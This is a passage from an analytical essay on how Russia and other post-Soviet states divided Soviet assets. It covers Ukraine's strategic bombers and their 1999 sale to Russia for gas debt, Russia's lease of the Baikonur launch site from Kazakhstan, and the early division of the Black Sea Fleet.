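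From 2014, Russia began replacing its Ukrainian suppliers. In August 2014 a factory in Voronezh announced a billion-ruble contract (then about $28 million) to make fuel tanks for liquid-fuel rocket engines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia suspended the Dnepr program in early 2015. Russian space officials had said that Makeyev could convert the missiles without Ukrainian help, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Suspends Russian-Ukrainian Nuclear Missile Conversion Program*.

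Pivdenmash at first left Russian requests for help with two Zenit launches from Baikonur unanswered. In April 2015 it agreed to service the launches, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine to Help Russia Launch Space Rockets Despite Ban on Defense Cooperation* (2015). Russia had annexed Crimea a year earlier and was backing a war in eastern Ukraine, so the decision is hard to explain except by the factory's need for work.

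The Carnegie Endowment expected Russia's decision to stop buying the Zenit to hurt Russia as well, and it probably did. But Russia had the money and design bureaus to replace what it lost, even if this caused delays. Ukraine could not replace Russia as a customer so easily, because few countries buy large rockets and those that do usually prefer to build their own.

Pivdenne did return to military work. It designed the Sapsan, a short-range ballistic missile with a conventional warhead, for Ukraine's army. This was close to Konyukhov's 1992 proposal to replace the SS-24s with precise conventional weapons.

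The revival also made the works, which had supplied and maintained Russia's heaviest missiles for decades, a target. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new missile designed without the works' help, at Dnipro. It was the weapon's first use in combat. Kyiv Post reported suggestions that Pivdenne was among the targets, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that the strike had hit a large Soviet-era complex that made missiles.

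### Why Washington treated a missile differently from a warhead

American officials treated the missiles and bombers in Ukraine as Ukrainian but avoided saying who owned the warheads. Steven Pifer writes in a forum with colleagues that the officials did not object when Ukraine transferred some SS-19 missiles and Tu-160 bombers to Russia in return for debt relief.

The difference comes from the arms control treaties rather than property law. Under the Vienna convention, missiles and warheads are both movable property, and both would probably go into the common pool for the successors to share. START, by contrast, limited missiles, their silos and bombers, and the Lisbon Protocol had made Ukraine responsible for carrying out the cuts on its territory. It could not easily eliminate a bomber over which it had no authority. The NPT forbids non-nuclear states to control nuclear weapons and explosive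 devices, but it does not mention the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. The Ukrainian foreign ministry had noticed this in 1993, when it concluded that Ukraine would technically be keeping its promises if it had missiles but no warheads. The United States could therefore call a bomber Ukrainian without recognizing a sixth nuclear power, but it could not safely do the same with a warhead.

Only Russia could dismantle the warheads, but workers could cut up the bombers on Ukrainian airfields with American money from the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. To fund that work, the United States needed a contract with the Ukrainian government.

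Although the bombers were called Ukrainian, Ukraine could not do as it liked with them. It could scrap them, convert them to other uses or send them to Russia, which had bombers of the same types and was a party to the same treaty. The United States would surely have reacted very differently to a sale to a third country.

### The bombers at Pryluky and Uzyn

Ukraine inherited 44 heavy bombers: 19 Tu-160s and 25 Tu-95MSs. The Tu-160, a supersonic jet, was the Soviet Union's most modern bomber. The Tu-95MS is a slower propeller aircraft. Both carried the Kh-55, a long-range nuclear cruise missile.

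The Tu-160s mattered most to Russia. The Soviet air force had based its only operational regiment of them at Pryluky in northern Ukraine, which left Russia with a handful of test aircraft. Russia also had only 22 Tu-95MSs, while Kazakhstan had 40, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Once Had The World's Largest Tu-160 Blackjack Bomber Fleet*. Kazakhstan later gave its 40 to Russia in exchange for smaller tactical aircraft that it could use.

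Bomber crews could fly their aircraft out of Ukraine within hours, as the crews of six Su-24M tactical bombers did on 13 February 1992. They took off from the base at Starokostiantyniv for Belarus, supposedly for training, and flew on to Russia. In a telegram to Yeltsin, Kravchuk said that officers of the division had planned the operation. He demanded the return of the aircraft, the men responsible and the division's flag, which they had taken with them. Russia never returned the aircraft.

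Ukraine had a claim to the heavy bombers because they were based on its territory, but it kept them because the units at Pryluky and Uzyn had taken the Ukrainian military oath by the middle of 1992. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, the mostly Slavic crews flew their Tu-95MSs to Russia.

Despite the oath, Ukraine could not keep the bombers flying. Russia had designed and built both types and their cruise missiles, and Ukraine, which was giving up nuclear weapons, had no missions for the bombers. They sat on the ground and deteriorated. When Russia later bought some of them, its technicians had to take them out of storage before they could fly.

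Most ended up as scrap. The last came apart at a ceremony at Uzyn on 17 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Eliminates Last of Its Strategic Bombers*. The full count is in NTI's *Ukraine Bomber Decommissioning* (2021), which adds five Tu-95MSs that came from Russia for dismantling. It divides Ukraine's own 44 aircraft into 15 Tu-160s and 29 Tu-95MSs, but this must be wrong. The Arms Control Association's totals for each type, less the five Russian aircraft, match Budjeryn's figures exactly:

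| | Inherited by Ukraine | Added from Russia | Scrapped, converted or put in a museum | Transferred to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-160 | 19 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Tu-95MS | 25 | 5 | 27 | 3 |
| Kh-55 cruise missiles | 1,068 | 0 | 483 | 575 to 582 |

Sources differ by a few missiles, but their figures support the higher estimates of how many cruise missiles Ukraine had. The United States paid $13 million for the work on the 38 bombers and 483 missiles that Russia did not take. One aircraft of each type went to a museum in Poltava, and two Tu-95MSs became environmental survey aircraft.

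### Eleven bombers for a gas debt

Russia and Ukraine haggled over the bombers for eight years. They nearly reached a deal in 1995, but Russia complained that the aircraft were too run down and that Ukraine wanted too much for them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Aviation Gets a Boost*. The aircraft can only have deteriorated further by 1999, so something else must have changed Russia's mind. NATO had just fought an air war against Yugoslavia in which cruise missiles played a large part, which presumably made long-range bombers look more valuable to Russia. Ukraine would also have to scrap any bombers it had not sold by the START deadline of December 2001, so Russia could not wait much longer for the price to fall.

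In 1999 Ukraine signed an agreement with Russia in Yalta to hand over eight Tu-160s, three Tu-95MSs and 575 cruise missiles in exchange for a reduction in its natural gas debt. Russian air force officers went to Ukraine to prepare the aircraft, which took at least ten working days for each, according to FlightGlobal. The first two flew to the Russian base at Engels, near Saratov, on 5 November. Interfax's *Russia to Receive Last Gas-Debt Bombers from Ukraine* reported that the last two Tu-160s were due on 18 February 2000, a day after trains had left with some 600 cruise missiles and airfield equipment.

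FlightGlobal, the Jamestown Foundation's *Ex-Soviet Strategic Bombers Out…* and NTI all put the debt reduction at 285 million dollars. A different figure appeared in 2024, when journalists from Schemes, RFE/RL's investigative project in Ukraine, found the agreement in an archive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Tu-160 bombers handed over by Ukraine in 1999* (2024) gives the price as 275 million hryvnias, or about 6.6 million dollars.

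That conversion uses the 2024 exchange rate. At the 1999 rate of between four and five hryvnias to the dollar, the sum would have been about 60 million dollars, but even that is probably too low. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia using bombers it received from Ukraine in 1999, RFE/RL reports* covers the same investigation and gives 275 million dollars, which is close to the figure in all the reports from the time, so "hryvnias" looks like a mistake for "dollars". Jamestown's total includes the associated equipment, which may account for the remaining 10 million dollars.

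If the missiles and equipment are valued at zero, 285 million dollars for 11 aircraft comes to about 26 million each. The Tu-160 was obviously worth more than the Tu-95MS, and if it was worth twice as much, the prices work out at 30 million and 15 million each. If the missiles were worth even 100,000 dollars apiece, they would account for about 58 million of the total, lowering the average per aircraft to around 21 million. A range of 20 to 30 million dollars per aircraft is reasonable, but these are only rough averages because the published accounts give no separate prices.

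Russia also paid by reducing Ukraine's gas debt rather than in cash. Ukraine had been behind on its gas bills for years, and Russia might never have collected all of the debt, so the reduction was probably worth less to both sides than its face value.

Jamestown called the deal "a remarkable bargain" for Russia. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price was a tenth of the real value, which would make the aircraft and missiles worth 2.75 billion dollars, or 250 million for each bomber. This seems much too high for grounded aircraft with only one possible buyer, and may be closer to the cost of building new ones. Ukraine had first asked for about 850 million dollars, roughly three times what it got. Scrapping the bombers, the alternative to selling them, would have earned Ukraine little beyond the value of the metal.

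The eight Tu-160s gave Russia its first substantial force of the type, which it has used against Ukraine. No one in Kyiv seems to have factored that risk into the sale price. Schemes traced ten of the transferred aircraft by comparing old serial numbers with aviation registries, and found that at least six of the Tu-160s were still in service in 2024. Militarnyi's *Russia shells Ukraine with cruise missiles handed over by Kyiv to Moscow* reports that Schemes also matched numbers on wreckage to more than ten of the cruise missiles from the 1999 deal. One of them hit a house in the Kyiv region and injured a child.

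Ukraine could have scrapped these 11 bombers along with the others, at American expense, and Russia would then have had to build its own Tu-160s or do without them. Ukraine could not have kept any of the bombers for its own defense, because START required it to eliminate them by the end of 2001 and it could hardly have kept them flying without Russian parts.

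## The Baikonur launch site and its lease

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in 1961 from Baikonur, on the steppe of southern Kazakhstan. Unlike the bombers based in Kazakhstan, which crews could fly out within hours, the launch site could not be moved. Kazakhstan has owned it since the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and Russia has continued to use it for a rent that has not changed since 1994.

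### What stood there in 1991

The Soviet Union began building the site in 1955 near Tyuratam, on the Syr Darya river. To disguise the location, it named the site after a small town some 500 kilometers away, according to Hosková (1999) in *The 1994 Baikonur Agreements in Operation*. The complex covers 6,717 square kilometers, slightly more than Delaware, as Keranen notes in *Baikonur* (2024).

The Republic of Kazakhstan (2010) published the lease with an annex that lists the facilities. They included launch complexes for the Proton, the heavy rocket that carried satellites to high orbits, and two for the Soyuz, which carried crews. Others served the Zenit, Tsyklon and Rokot rockets. The site also had a runway for Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, along with tracking stations, a plant for liquid oxygen and nitrogen, a power station, railways, a hospital and bakeries. Workers and their families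 lived in the closed town of Leninsk, now also called Baikonur. The annex also marks out 22 zones across Kazakhstan where rockets could drop their spent stages on the way up. Together these cover about 4.1 million hectares, roughly the area of Switzerland.

### Why neither country could manage without the other

Russia had one working launch site of its own, Plesetsk, near the Arctic Circle. A rocket launched eastward gets a push from the Earth's rotation, and the push weakens toward the poles. The push adds about 320 meters per second at Baikonur, at 46 degrees north, but only about 210 at Plesetsk, at 63 degrees. Most large communications satellites orbit above the equator, and a rocket launched from farther north burns more fuel to get them there. Plesetsk also could not launch the Proton rocket.

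Yury Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, told the Russian parliament that new launch facilities inside Russia would take 10 to 12 years and about $2 billion to build. He added that Russia had $1.2 billion in foreign contracts for launches from Baikonur, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Will Lease Cosmodrome*. Twenty years' rent at $115 million a year comes to $2.3 billion, not much more than the cost of a replacement that Russia could not have used for a decade, and the foreign contracts would cover the first ten years' rent. The deputies still disliked paying. "Why should we lease what we made ourselves?" asked the Communist Oleg Mironov, who eventually accepted the lease.

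Kazakhstan had the site but very little to launch from it. Koptev put Russia's share of the launches at 98 percent. In *Правовое положение космодрома «Байконур»*, Lyapunov (1994), a Moscow law student, described other ways Baikonur depended on Russia. Russian organizations operated the facilities, Russian institutes trained the staff, and Russia provided more than 90 percent of the money. Russia also had most of the rest of the Soviet space network, which Baikonur needed to operate. Lyapunov argued from the Russian side throughout, but Kazakhstan had accepted a similar imbalance in May 1992, when the two countries agreed that Kazakhstan's contribution to the running costs would not exceed 6 percent of Russia's.

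### Two authorities in one town

The CIS states first tried to share the Soviet space program. On 30 December 1991, in Minsk, nine of them agreed to run joint space programs and share the costs and profits. Ukraine did not sign. Another agreement the same day placed Baikonur under the CIS joint command as a military facility but did not settle who owned it.

An agreement reached in Tashkent on 15 May 1992, the day Kazakhstan joined the collective security treaty, gave each republic ownership of the space facilities on its territory. Ten days later, Russia and Kazakhstan confirmed that Baikonur belonged to Kazakhstan and assigned its use to the CIS strategic forces, in practice the Russian-led military space forces. The joint CIS command ended a year later, so the site's assigned user no longer existed.

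Kazakhstan began to take over parts of the site in 1993. It imposed customs checks on supplies, stationed interior ministry troops in Leninsk, and gave its aerospace agency the right to manage facilities that the Russian defense ministry was operating. Russia protested in a diplomatic note that September. Lyapunov lists these steps as breaches of the 1992 agreements and describes the result as dual power. According to The Moscow Times' *Russians, Kazakhs Set Space Base Lease*, by October 1994 Kazakh counterintelligence was guarding the installations while Russians ran the space operations, and Leninsk had Russian police and a Kazakh prosecutor.

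Meanwhile the town decayed. Poor conditions led soldiers to riot there in February 1994, and several people died. Sergei Gorbunov, a spokesman for Russia's military space forces, said that until then "nobody wanted to finance something that belonged to another country without any guarantees." Kazakhstan could not pay for the upkeep itself.

Sergey Sopov, the first head of Kazakhstan's space agency, wanted to lease Russia only part of Baikonur and invite Europeans and Americans to launch from the rest. The two governments also discussed an international company to run the site. Russia eventually leased the whole complex. Kazakhstan had held out for $150 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Lease Space Site in Kazakhstan*, but settled for $115 million.

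### The 1994 agreements

Boris Yeltsin and Nursultan Nazarbayev signed an agreement on basic principles in Moscow on 28 March 1994. The two governments signed the detailed lease on 10 December. The text is in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Lease Agreement for the Baikonur Complex* (1995), and its main terms were these:

| Subject | Terms in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Kazakhstan owns all facilities and property at the site as of 31 August 1991. Whoever pays for later additions owns them. |
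| Use | Russia rents the whole complex, including the town, for civil, military and commercial programs. |
| Rent | $115 million a year in quarterly installments, with no other taxes or fees. The governments may agree to settle part of it without cash. |
| Term | 20 years, then another 10 unless either side gives notice six months before the end. |
| Law and policing | Russian law applies to Russian soldiers, civilian staff and their families. Kazakh courts and prosecutors protect the constitutional rights of Kazakh citizens. Russia provides security and public order. |
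| Officials | The two presidents jointly appoint the head of the town, on Russia's proposal. The Russian president appoints the site's commander in agreement with the Kazakh president. |
| Launches | Russia submits a plan each year and gives five days' notice of each launch. Kazakhstan must agree to plans for test launches. |
| Kazakhstan's duties | It may inspect the condition of the facilities but may not hinder Russia's use of them, directly or indirectly. |
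| Accidents | Russia is liable for damage from its own launches. |
| Subletting | Russia needs Kazakhstan's consent. |
| End of the lease | Russia returns everything in usable condition, allowing for wear. It can claim the remaining value of improvements that Kazakhstan approved. |

The ownership clause gave Kazakhstan more than the Vienna convention would have, since it covered the movable equipment as well as the land and buildings. It applied to all of this property as it stood three and a half months before Kazakhstan declared independence. Russia could accept these terms because it was getting the use of everything anyway.

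Russian officials told reporters that the site and the town would be entirely under Russian jurisdiction. But the text divides legal authority mainly by citizenship and employment, and Kazakhstan kept a court and a prosecutor in the town. The March agreement allowed only Kazakh currency for cash payments at the site, but in October The Moscow Times reported that residents would use Russian currency. Both currencies were still circulating in 2012, and people generally preferred the ruble.

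Yeltsin's decree of 24 October 1994 (translated in UNOOSA's *Russian Presidential Edict No 2005*, 1994) provided for a special force of 16,000 men to keep the complex working through 1996, paid for from the space agency's budget. Russia also took on the upkeep of the town. According to FlightGlobal, it had to spend $50 million a year on infrastructure on top of the rent.

Kazakhstan did not receive all the early rent as cash. Koptev told the Russian parliament that it had agreed to take part of the rent in Russian goods. When the two countries exchanged ratification documents in September 1995, Kazakhstan said it would use the rent to pay off its state debt to Russia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Baikonur Leased*. This would let Russia pay for the site partly by cancelling debt it might otherwise have struggled to collect, as it later did when it accepted bombers from Ukraine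 in exchange for gas debt.

### The extension to 2050

Vladimir Putin and Nazarbayev extended the lease to 2050 in Astana on 9 January 2004, ten years before the first term was due to end. Kazakhstan had been asking for a higher rent or a share of the profits from commercial launches, but Russian officials had refused, according to The Moscow Times' *Cosmodrome Lease Extended Until 2050*. Russia had also threatened to move its military launches to Plesetsk and Svobodny, a site in the Russian Far East, and some commercial ones to Kourou in French Guiana. The rent stayed at $115 million. In return, Russia agreed to build a cleaner launch complex called Baiterek with Kazakhstan and to phase out rockets that burned highly toxic fuel.

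Putin signed Russia's ratification of the extension in June 2005, but Kazakhstan did not ratify it until April 2010, after Russia had indicated that it would otherwise suspend work on Baiterek, according to Airport Technology. The lease itself still gave the old term of 20 years plus 10 until 2021, when Kazakhstan's parliament approved an amendment with the new date.

The lease might also end before 2050. Article 9 of the 2004 agreement lets either side terminate that agreement on 12 months' notice. It is doubtful that this would also end the lease, now that the lease has its own end date, but a government that wanted to leave or get better terms could at least give notice and argue that it does.

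### What $115 million is worth now

Nothing in the lease adjusts the rent for inflation. American consumer prices have risen by about 2.5 percent a year on average since 1994, so over the 32 years to 2026 they have multiplied by

1.025³² ≈ 2.2

Prices have risen by a factor of 2.2 since 1994, so the $115 million Kazakhstan receives in rent each year is now worth about $52 million in 1994 dollars. The rent would have to be about $253 million to have kept its value. If inflation continues at the same rate, the payment for 2050 will be worth about $29 million in 1994 dollars.

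Kazakh officials have sometimes complained about the rent. In November 2005 Serik Turzhanov, a spokesman for the Kazakh space company Kazkosmos, said that the real rate was $350 million and that Russia got a discount as a friend, according to *Kazakhstan Will Not Lower Rent For Baikonur Space Center* (2005). He valued the site at $23 billion. Neither figure is very meaningful, because a launch site with one likely tenant has no market price.

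More recently, Kazakhstan's minister for digital development, Zhaslan Madiyev, has defended the rent of $115 million as "completely adequate", according to Volkov's *Baikonur*. Madiyev conceded that the dollar had lost value, but argued that Kazakhstan's costs are in tenge, its national currency, which has had higher inflation. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a weaker tenge means more tenge for each dollar, but higher prices in Kazakhstan use up the gain.

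A better argument for the rent is that Kazakhstan would struggle to earn as much from the site in any other way. By 2012 Russia was spending $160 million a year to run Baikonur, more than it paid in rent. Without a tenant, Kazakhstan would lose the rent and have to cover the running costs itself.

Russia also rents military test ranges in Kazakhstan, including Sary Shagan. ПРАЙМ's *Минфин Казахстана ожидает от России $135 миллионов за аренду "Байконура"* (2026) gives a rate of $2.33 a hectare at Sary Shagan, including the installations. Baikonur costs about $170 a hectare, or $24 if the zones for falling rocket stages count as rented land. Steppe land is evidently cheap, so Russia is paying the higher price at Baikonur for the launch pads.

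### The launch ban of 1999

On 5 July 1999 a Proton rocket blew up soon after launch, and a piece of about 200 kilograms landed in a village backyard in the Karaganda region. No one was hurt. Kazakhstan banned further launches and made clear that it also wanted its rent, since Russia had paid nothing that year. The Kazakh authorities put the debt at $12 million. This is less than half of one quarterly installment, so Russia may have owed only part of the rent in cash.

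The timing suited Kazakhstan because Russia needed to launch a cargo ship to its aging space station, Mir, and Russian officials warned that the station could otherwise fall to Earth. Within about ten days, Russia had agreed to pay the arrears and compensation, and Kazakhstan had allowed launches of all rockets except the Proton to resume. At the end of the month, both governments signed a statement that the crash had caused no major environmental damage.

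Hosková concludes that the ban was probably unlawful. The lease forbids Kazakhstan to hinder Russia's use of the site and gives it no right to stop launches. International law would have let Kazakhstan suspend the lease for a "material" breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the lease's purpose. She thinks late rent does not qualify, because the purpose stated in the preamble is to preserve and develop the complex. She also thinks Kazakhstan could not have justified the ban as retaliation, since halting much of a country's space program is disproportionate to a late payment.

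Her point about proportion is convincing, but rent would normally be one of a lease's essential purposes, and a longer default might well have counted as a material breach. The legal weakness did not harm Kazakhstan, because the two governments had agreed to settle disputes by negotiation and had named no court or arbitrator. Russia could therefore resume launches quickly only by paying.

Another Proton exploded in July 2013 and spilled hundreds of tons of toxic fuel at the site. This time the dispute was over a $90 million cleanup bill, more than nine months' rent, according to *Russia approves deal to boost space ties with Kazakhstan*.

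Between the two accidents, Kazakhstan made a larger threat. In December 2012 the head of its space agency, Talgat Musabayev, told parliament that the 1994 agreement "has run its course" and that Nazarbayev had discussed a new one with Putin. The Moscow Times reported that Musabayev had suggested Kazakhstan could end the lease in stages, beginning with the Zenit launch complex. Instead, the two countries agreed in December 2013 on a three-year plan for sharing the site. Within weeks Musabayev complained that Russia was holding up the transfer of a launch complex it had promised.

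### Baiterek

Under the 2004 agreement, Baiterek was to launch Russia's new Angara rocket, which would replace the Proton and its toxic heptyl fuel. In 2012 Russia decided to launch the Angara from its own new site, Vostochny, instead. The project then switched to the Zenit complex at Site 45. But Ukraine built the Zenit, and after 2014 Russia could no longer count on getting it. Russia therefore developed the Soyuz-5, which Kazakhstan calls the Sunkar. In 2018 Russia agreed to transfer responsibility for Site 45 to Kazakhstan.

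Kazakhstan now had its own pad but had to prepare it for a rocket that only Russia made. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions hit the suppliers of Roscosmos, the Russian state space corporation, and reduced the Soyuz-5's chances of finding commercial customers, whose payments were supposed to help fund Baiterek. In March 2023 the Kazakh authorities seized Roscosmos property over $29.7 million in overdue payments for the project, according to Keranen. The disputed sum was about a quarter of the annual rent but was not owed under the lease.

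The Soyuz-5 made its maiden flight from Site 45 on 30 April 2026, more than 22 years after the agreement to build Baiterek. It carried a dummy payload on a planned suborbital trajectory (Qazinform, *Soyuz-5/Sunkar rocket completes maiden flight from modernized Baiterek launch site*). The responsible Kazakh ministry called the flight a step toward operating the country's own launch infrastructure (Amoyeva, *С космодрома «Байконур» прошел первый пуск ракеты-носителя «Союз-5»*, 2026). Roscosmos plans a second flight in 2027 and regular production after the third (Life.ru, *Роскосмос запланировал второй запуск новой ракеты «Союз-5» на 2027 год*, 2026). Baiterek cannot earn much until regular production begins.

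### Land returned at full rent

Russia has gradually been giving up parts of Baikonur it no longer needs. Keranen writes that it has handed back 234 facilities since 2022, although the TASS headline he cites says only that Russia had offered them. The lease lets Russia give up unused property if Kazakhstan agrees, but does not reduce the rent.

Madiyev presented this as a gain because Kazakhstan gets property back and still receives the same rent for what remains. The rent is indeed unchanged, but the returned property may not be worth much, since a tenant naturally gives back what it has stopped using. Kazakhstan then has to maintain or demolish it.

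### Russia's other launch sites

From the start, Russia wanted to depend less on Baikonur. In 1994 Gorbunov said that it meant to move all military launches to Plesetsk eventually, to protect its secrets. Russia also planned a new site in the Far East, but Vostochny, near the Chinese border, did not have its first launch until April 2016. Partly because of corruption, Vostochny had cost at least $4.6 billion by 2019, as much as 40 years' rent at Baikonur.

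Even so, Vostochny has not replaced Baikonur for crewed flights. On 27 November 2025, the launch of a Soyuz crew to the International Space Station damaged the pad's service cabin, a movable structure from which engineers work on the lower part of the rocket. Russia had no other pad for crewed launches, so it could not send anyone into space for about four months. Some experts expected repairs to take between six months and two years, according to The Moscow Times' *Repair Work at Baikonur Launchpad to Last Until Early 2026*. Roscosmos finished them by March 2026, in time to prepare for a cargo launch on 22 March, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Brings Crewed-Rocket Launch Pad Back Online at Baikonur* (2026).

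### Will Russia stay?

In spring 2025 Kazakh media reported that Russia might leave Baikonur between 2026 and 2028, as it prepared to withdraw from the International Space Station. In May Kazakhstan's Aerospace Committee denied that anyone was considering ending the lease early, according to The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Denies Russia Plans Early Exit From Baikonur Spaceport*. Moscow did not comment publicly at the time. In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, also denied that Russia planned to end its cooperation there. He told an interviewer that Russia worked from three sites: the "national" Vostochny, the "military" Plesetsk, and Baikonur, as RFE/RL's Kazakh service reported.

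Russia's plans for the Proton support what he said. It had expected to use the rocket through 2026, but in January it was negotiating with Kazakhstan to continue until 2031 or 2032, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Russia, Kazakhstan in talks to extend Proton-M rocket launches into 2030s* (2026). Bakanov later said the two countries had agreed to nine more launches. For Kazakhstan, this means more of the toxic fuel that Russia promised in 2004 to phase out. The Kazakh government also included the full $115 million rent in its draft budget for 2027. Baikonur was still launching cargo ships to the space station in late November 2026.

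Launches from Baikonur have become less frequent, and in September 2026 the head of the Baiterek joint venture, Aidyn Aimbetov, proposed opening the site to other countries and private companies. He blamed the decline on politics and international logistics, according to iXBT's *Байконур перестанет быть эксклюзивом для России* (2026). Sopov wanted something similar in the early 1990s. Bakanov welcomed Aimbetov's proposal and told Life.ru that it would increase demand for Russian rockets. Sopov sees the town as the main obstacle, because Russia controls access to it under the lease and foreign customers would have to pass through it to reach Kazakhstan's own pad.

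## The Sevastopol naval base and the early-warning radars

Russia still rents the Baikonur launch site from Kazakhstan, an ally. It also rented a naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea, from Ukraine, which did not want an alliance with it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia also depended on missile-warning radars in five former Soviet republics outside Russia, and its agreements over them had very different outcomes.

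### Ships that could leave and a harbor that could not

The Soviet Black Sea Fleet had its headquarters at Sevastopol, which the Russian Empire had founded as a naval port in 1783. Most people in Crimea were ethnic Russians, but the Soviet leadership had transferred the peninsula from the Russian republic to the Ukrainian one in 1954. The fleet's main harbor was therefore in Ukraine when the republics became independent.

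Nobody knew exactly how large the fleet was. Felgenhauer (1999), in *Ukraine, Russia, and the Black Sea Fleet Accords*, found counts ranging from 300 to 635 vessels and from 47,000 to 70,000 sailors, and the negotiators did not make a full inventory until late in the talks. Most of the fleet was old, and neither country could afford to maintain all of it. But the claim in both Felgenhauer and the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the newest ship was 17 years old cannot be right, since the cruiser *Slava*, later renamed *Moskva*, had entered service only in the early 1980s.

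In January 1992 Ukraine's defense minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, and a fellow minister declared that the Black Sea Fleet had always been Ukrainian. They claimed all of it except the ships carrying nuclear weapons, which would go to the CIS joint command. Boris Yeltsin claimed the whole fleet for Russia, then said that it belonged to the CIS. The fleet's commander, Admiral Kasatonov, argued that the whole fleet was strategic because many of its ships could carry nuclear weapons and it faced the American navy in the Mediterranean. Leonid Kravchuk replied that the ships would stop being strategic once their nuclear weapons were removed.

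According to the Russian General Staff's *Memo on the Problem of the Black Sea Fleet* (1993), Russia treated the fleet separately from the rest of the Soviet navy and claimed two thirds of it. Ukraine claimed the ships and bases on its territory as its share of the whole Soviet navy. The memo estimated that this division would have given Ukraine more than 90 percent of the fleet's men and equipment.

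Ukraine had the stronger argument, because Russia was keeping the Northern, Baltic and Pacific fleets, and a calculation that left them out ignored most of the property. In April 1994 Ukraine's ambassador in Moscow said that his country could claim 16 percent of the Soviet navy, matching its share of the Soviet debt, and that this came to more than the entire Black Sea Fleet. Under the Vienna convention, the ships would probably have gone into the common pool, as the missiles would have, while Ukraine would have received the harbor, piers and shore buildings outright.

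Russian officials mostly conceded that the land was Ukrainian, but they wanted to own a share of the installations on it. Ukraine would only lease them. This disagreement became the hardest part of the negotiations, and Felgenhauer concludes that the ships were never the main issue.

### A contest for the crews

In the spring of 1992, Kravchuk ordered the creation of a Ukrainian navy based on the Black Sea Fleet. According to Borysfen Intel's *How the Black Sea Fleet Was Divided “Fraternally”*, his decree provided for coordination with the CIS command. Yeltsin still responded with a decree placing the fleet under Russia, and the fleet's commanders sent armored vehicles into Sevastopol because of a rumor that Ukrainian militiamen were coming. The two presidents suspended their decrees after two telephone calls.

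In July the Ukrainian government announced that 97 percent of the fleet's officers had sworn allegiance to Ukraine. This is hard to believe, because if nearly all the officers had been loyal to Kyiv, many more ships could have defected than the single frigate that did so later that month. It raised the Ukrainian flag, left an exercise off Crimea and sailed for Odesa, and Russian-commanded ships and aircraft pursued it. Ukraine had used the military oath to win over the bomber units at Pryluky and Uzyn, but it failed to do this with the fleet, whose commander took orders from Moscow.

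Kravchuk and Yeltsin met near Yalta on 3 August 1992 and postponed the decision on the fleet. They took it out of the CIS forces and put it under their own joint command for three years. Each country would have an equal say over the top officers and supply half the crews. They also voided the oaths that sailors had sworn to Ukraine. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia and Ukraine Agree To Joint Control of Fleet*, Yeltsin hoped that nationalist feeling, which he called society's "illness," would cool in the meantime.

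The arrangement put Admiral Kasatonov under the authority of both governments, which disagreed about most of what he did. Ukraine accused him of ignoring its defense ministry and complained that it was paying for purely Russian activities. In May 1993 the crews of 203 vessels raised the Russian naval flag, partly because Ukraine paid them in a currency that was losing its value. In June the two presidents agreed to start dividing the fleet equally that September. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, Ukraine Agree To Split Black Sea Fleet* described the agreement as effectively scrapping the plan to keep the fleet under joint control until 1995.

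The General Staff's memo, dated 8 June 1993, recommended two ways to put pressure on Ukraine. Russia supplied 95 percent of the fleet's weapons and ammunition, 85 percent of its fuel and 80 percent of its spare parts, and could use these deliveries as leverage. It could also question whether the 1954 transfer of Crimea had been lawful. The memo went to Sergei Stepashin, who chaired the Russian parliament's defense and security committee. A month later the parliament voted 166 to 0 to declare Sevastopol part of Russia. Yeltsin said he was "ashamed" of the vote. Nothing shows that the deputies were following the memo, and nationalists had been making this claim since 1992.

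### The Massandra offer

At Massandra in September 1993, where they also negotiated over the warheads, Kravchuk and Yeltsin discussed a deal in which Russia would write off Ukrainian debt in return for all or part of Ukraine's half of the fleet. Kravchuk said Ukraine did not need its half. Morozov publicly disowned the plan and later called it a verbal understanding rather than an agreement. Dmytro Pavlychko of the Rada's foreign relations committee asked whether Ukraine could not have found other buyers.

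Ukraine probably could not have sold most of the ships to another country. Their weapons and parts came from Russia, so few other navies could have operated them, and the alternative was usually to scrap them. Ukraine later had the same problem with its bombers. Pavlychko's objection made more sense as a complaint about timing, because Russia was asking for the ships just when Ukraine could not pay its gas bills.

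The two navies came close to fighting the following April. A Russian research vessel left Odesa with navigation equipment worth $10 million, and Ukrainian ships failed to stop it. Ukrainian commandos then seized a fleet base near the city and arrested three Russian officers. Within days Kravchuk and Yeltsin signed an agreement that would leave Russia with 80 to 85 percent of the ships. Kravchuk also accepted for the first time that Russia could lease the port of Sevastopol. He explained that thousands of Russian officers lived there with their families and that Ukraine could not house them elsewhere.

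Yeltsin and the new Ukrainian president, Leonid Kuchma, set the exact proportions at Sochi in June 1995, with 81.7 percent of the vessels going to Russia and 18.3 percent to Ukraine. The two countries took another two years to agree on the base. Russia wanted all the naval facilities in Sevastopol and suggested that the Ukrainian navy move to Odesa, while Ukraine wanted to lease out some bays and use the rest. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an agreement of February 1996 collapsed within two months because the Russian defense minister stopped the division over this question.

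Georgia also wanted a share of the fleet, some of which had been based at its port of Poti, and Ukraine supported its claim to 32 vessels. Russia answered that Georgia had not belonged to the CIS in January 1992, when the members decided to divide the fleet. Georgia was in a civil war when the ships left Poti and could not keep them there, but it received some vessels in October 1997.

### The agreements of May 1997

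The prime ministers, Viktor Chernomyrdin and Pavlo Lazarenko, signed three agreements in Kyiv on 28 May 1997. The Moscow Journal of International Law printed the Russian text without the annexes that list the ships and facilities. The main terms were these:

| Subject | Terms in 1997 |
|---|---|
| Ships | An equal division, after which Ukraine passed most of its half to Russia. Russia ended up with 81.7 percent and Ukraine with 18.3 percent. |
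| Price of the ships | $526.5 million, which Russia deducted from Ukraine's debt |
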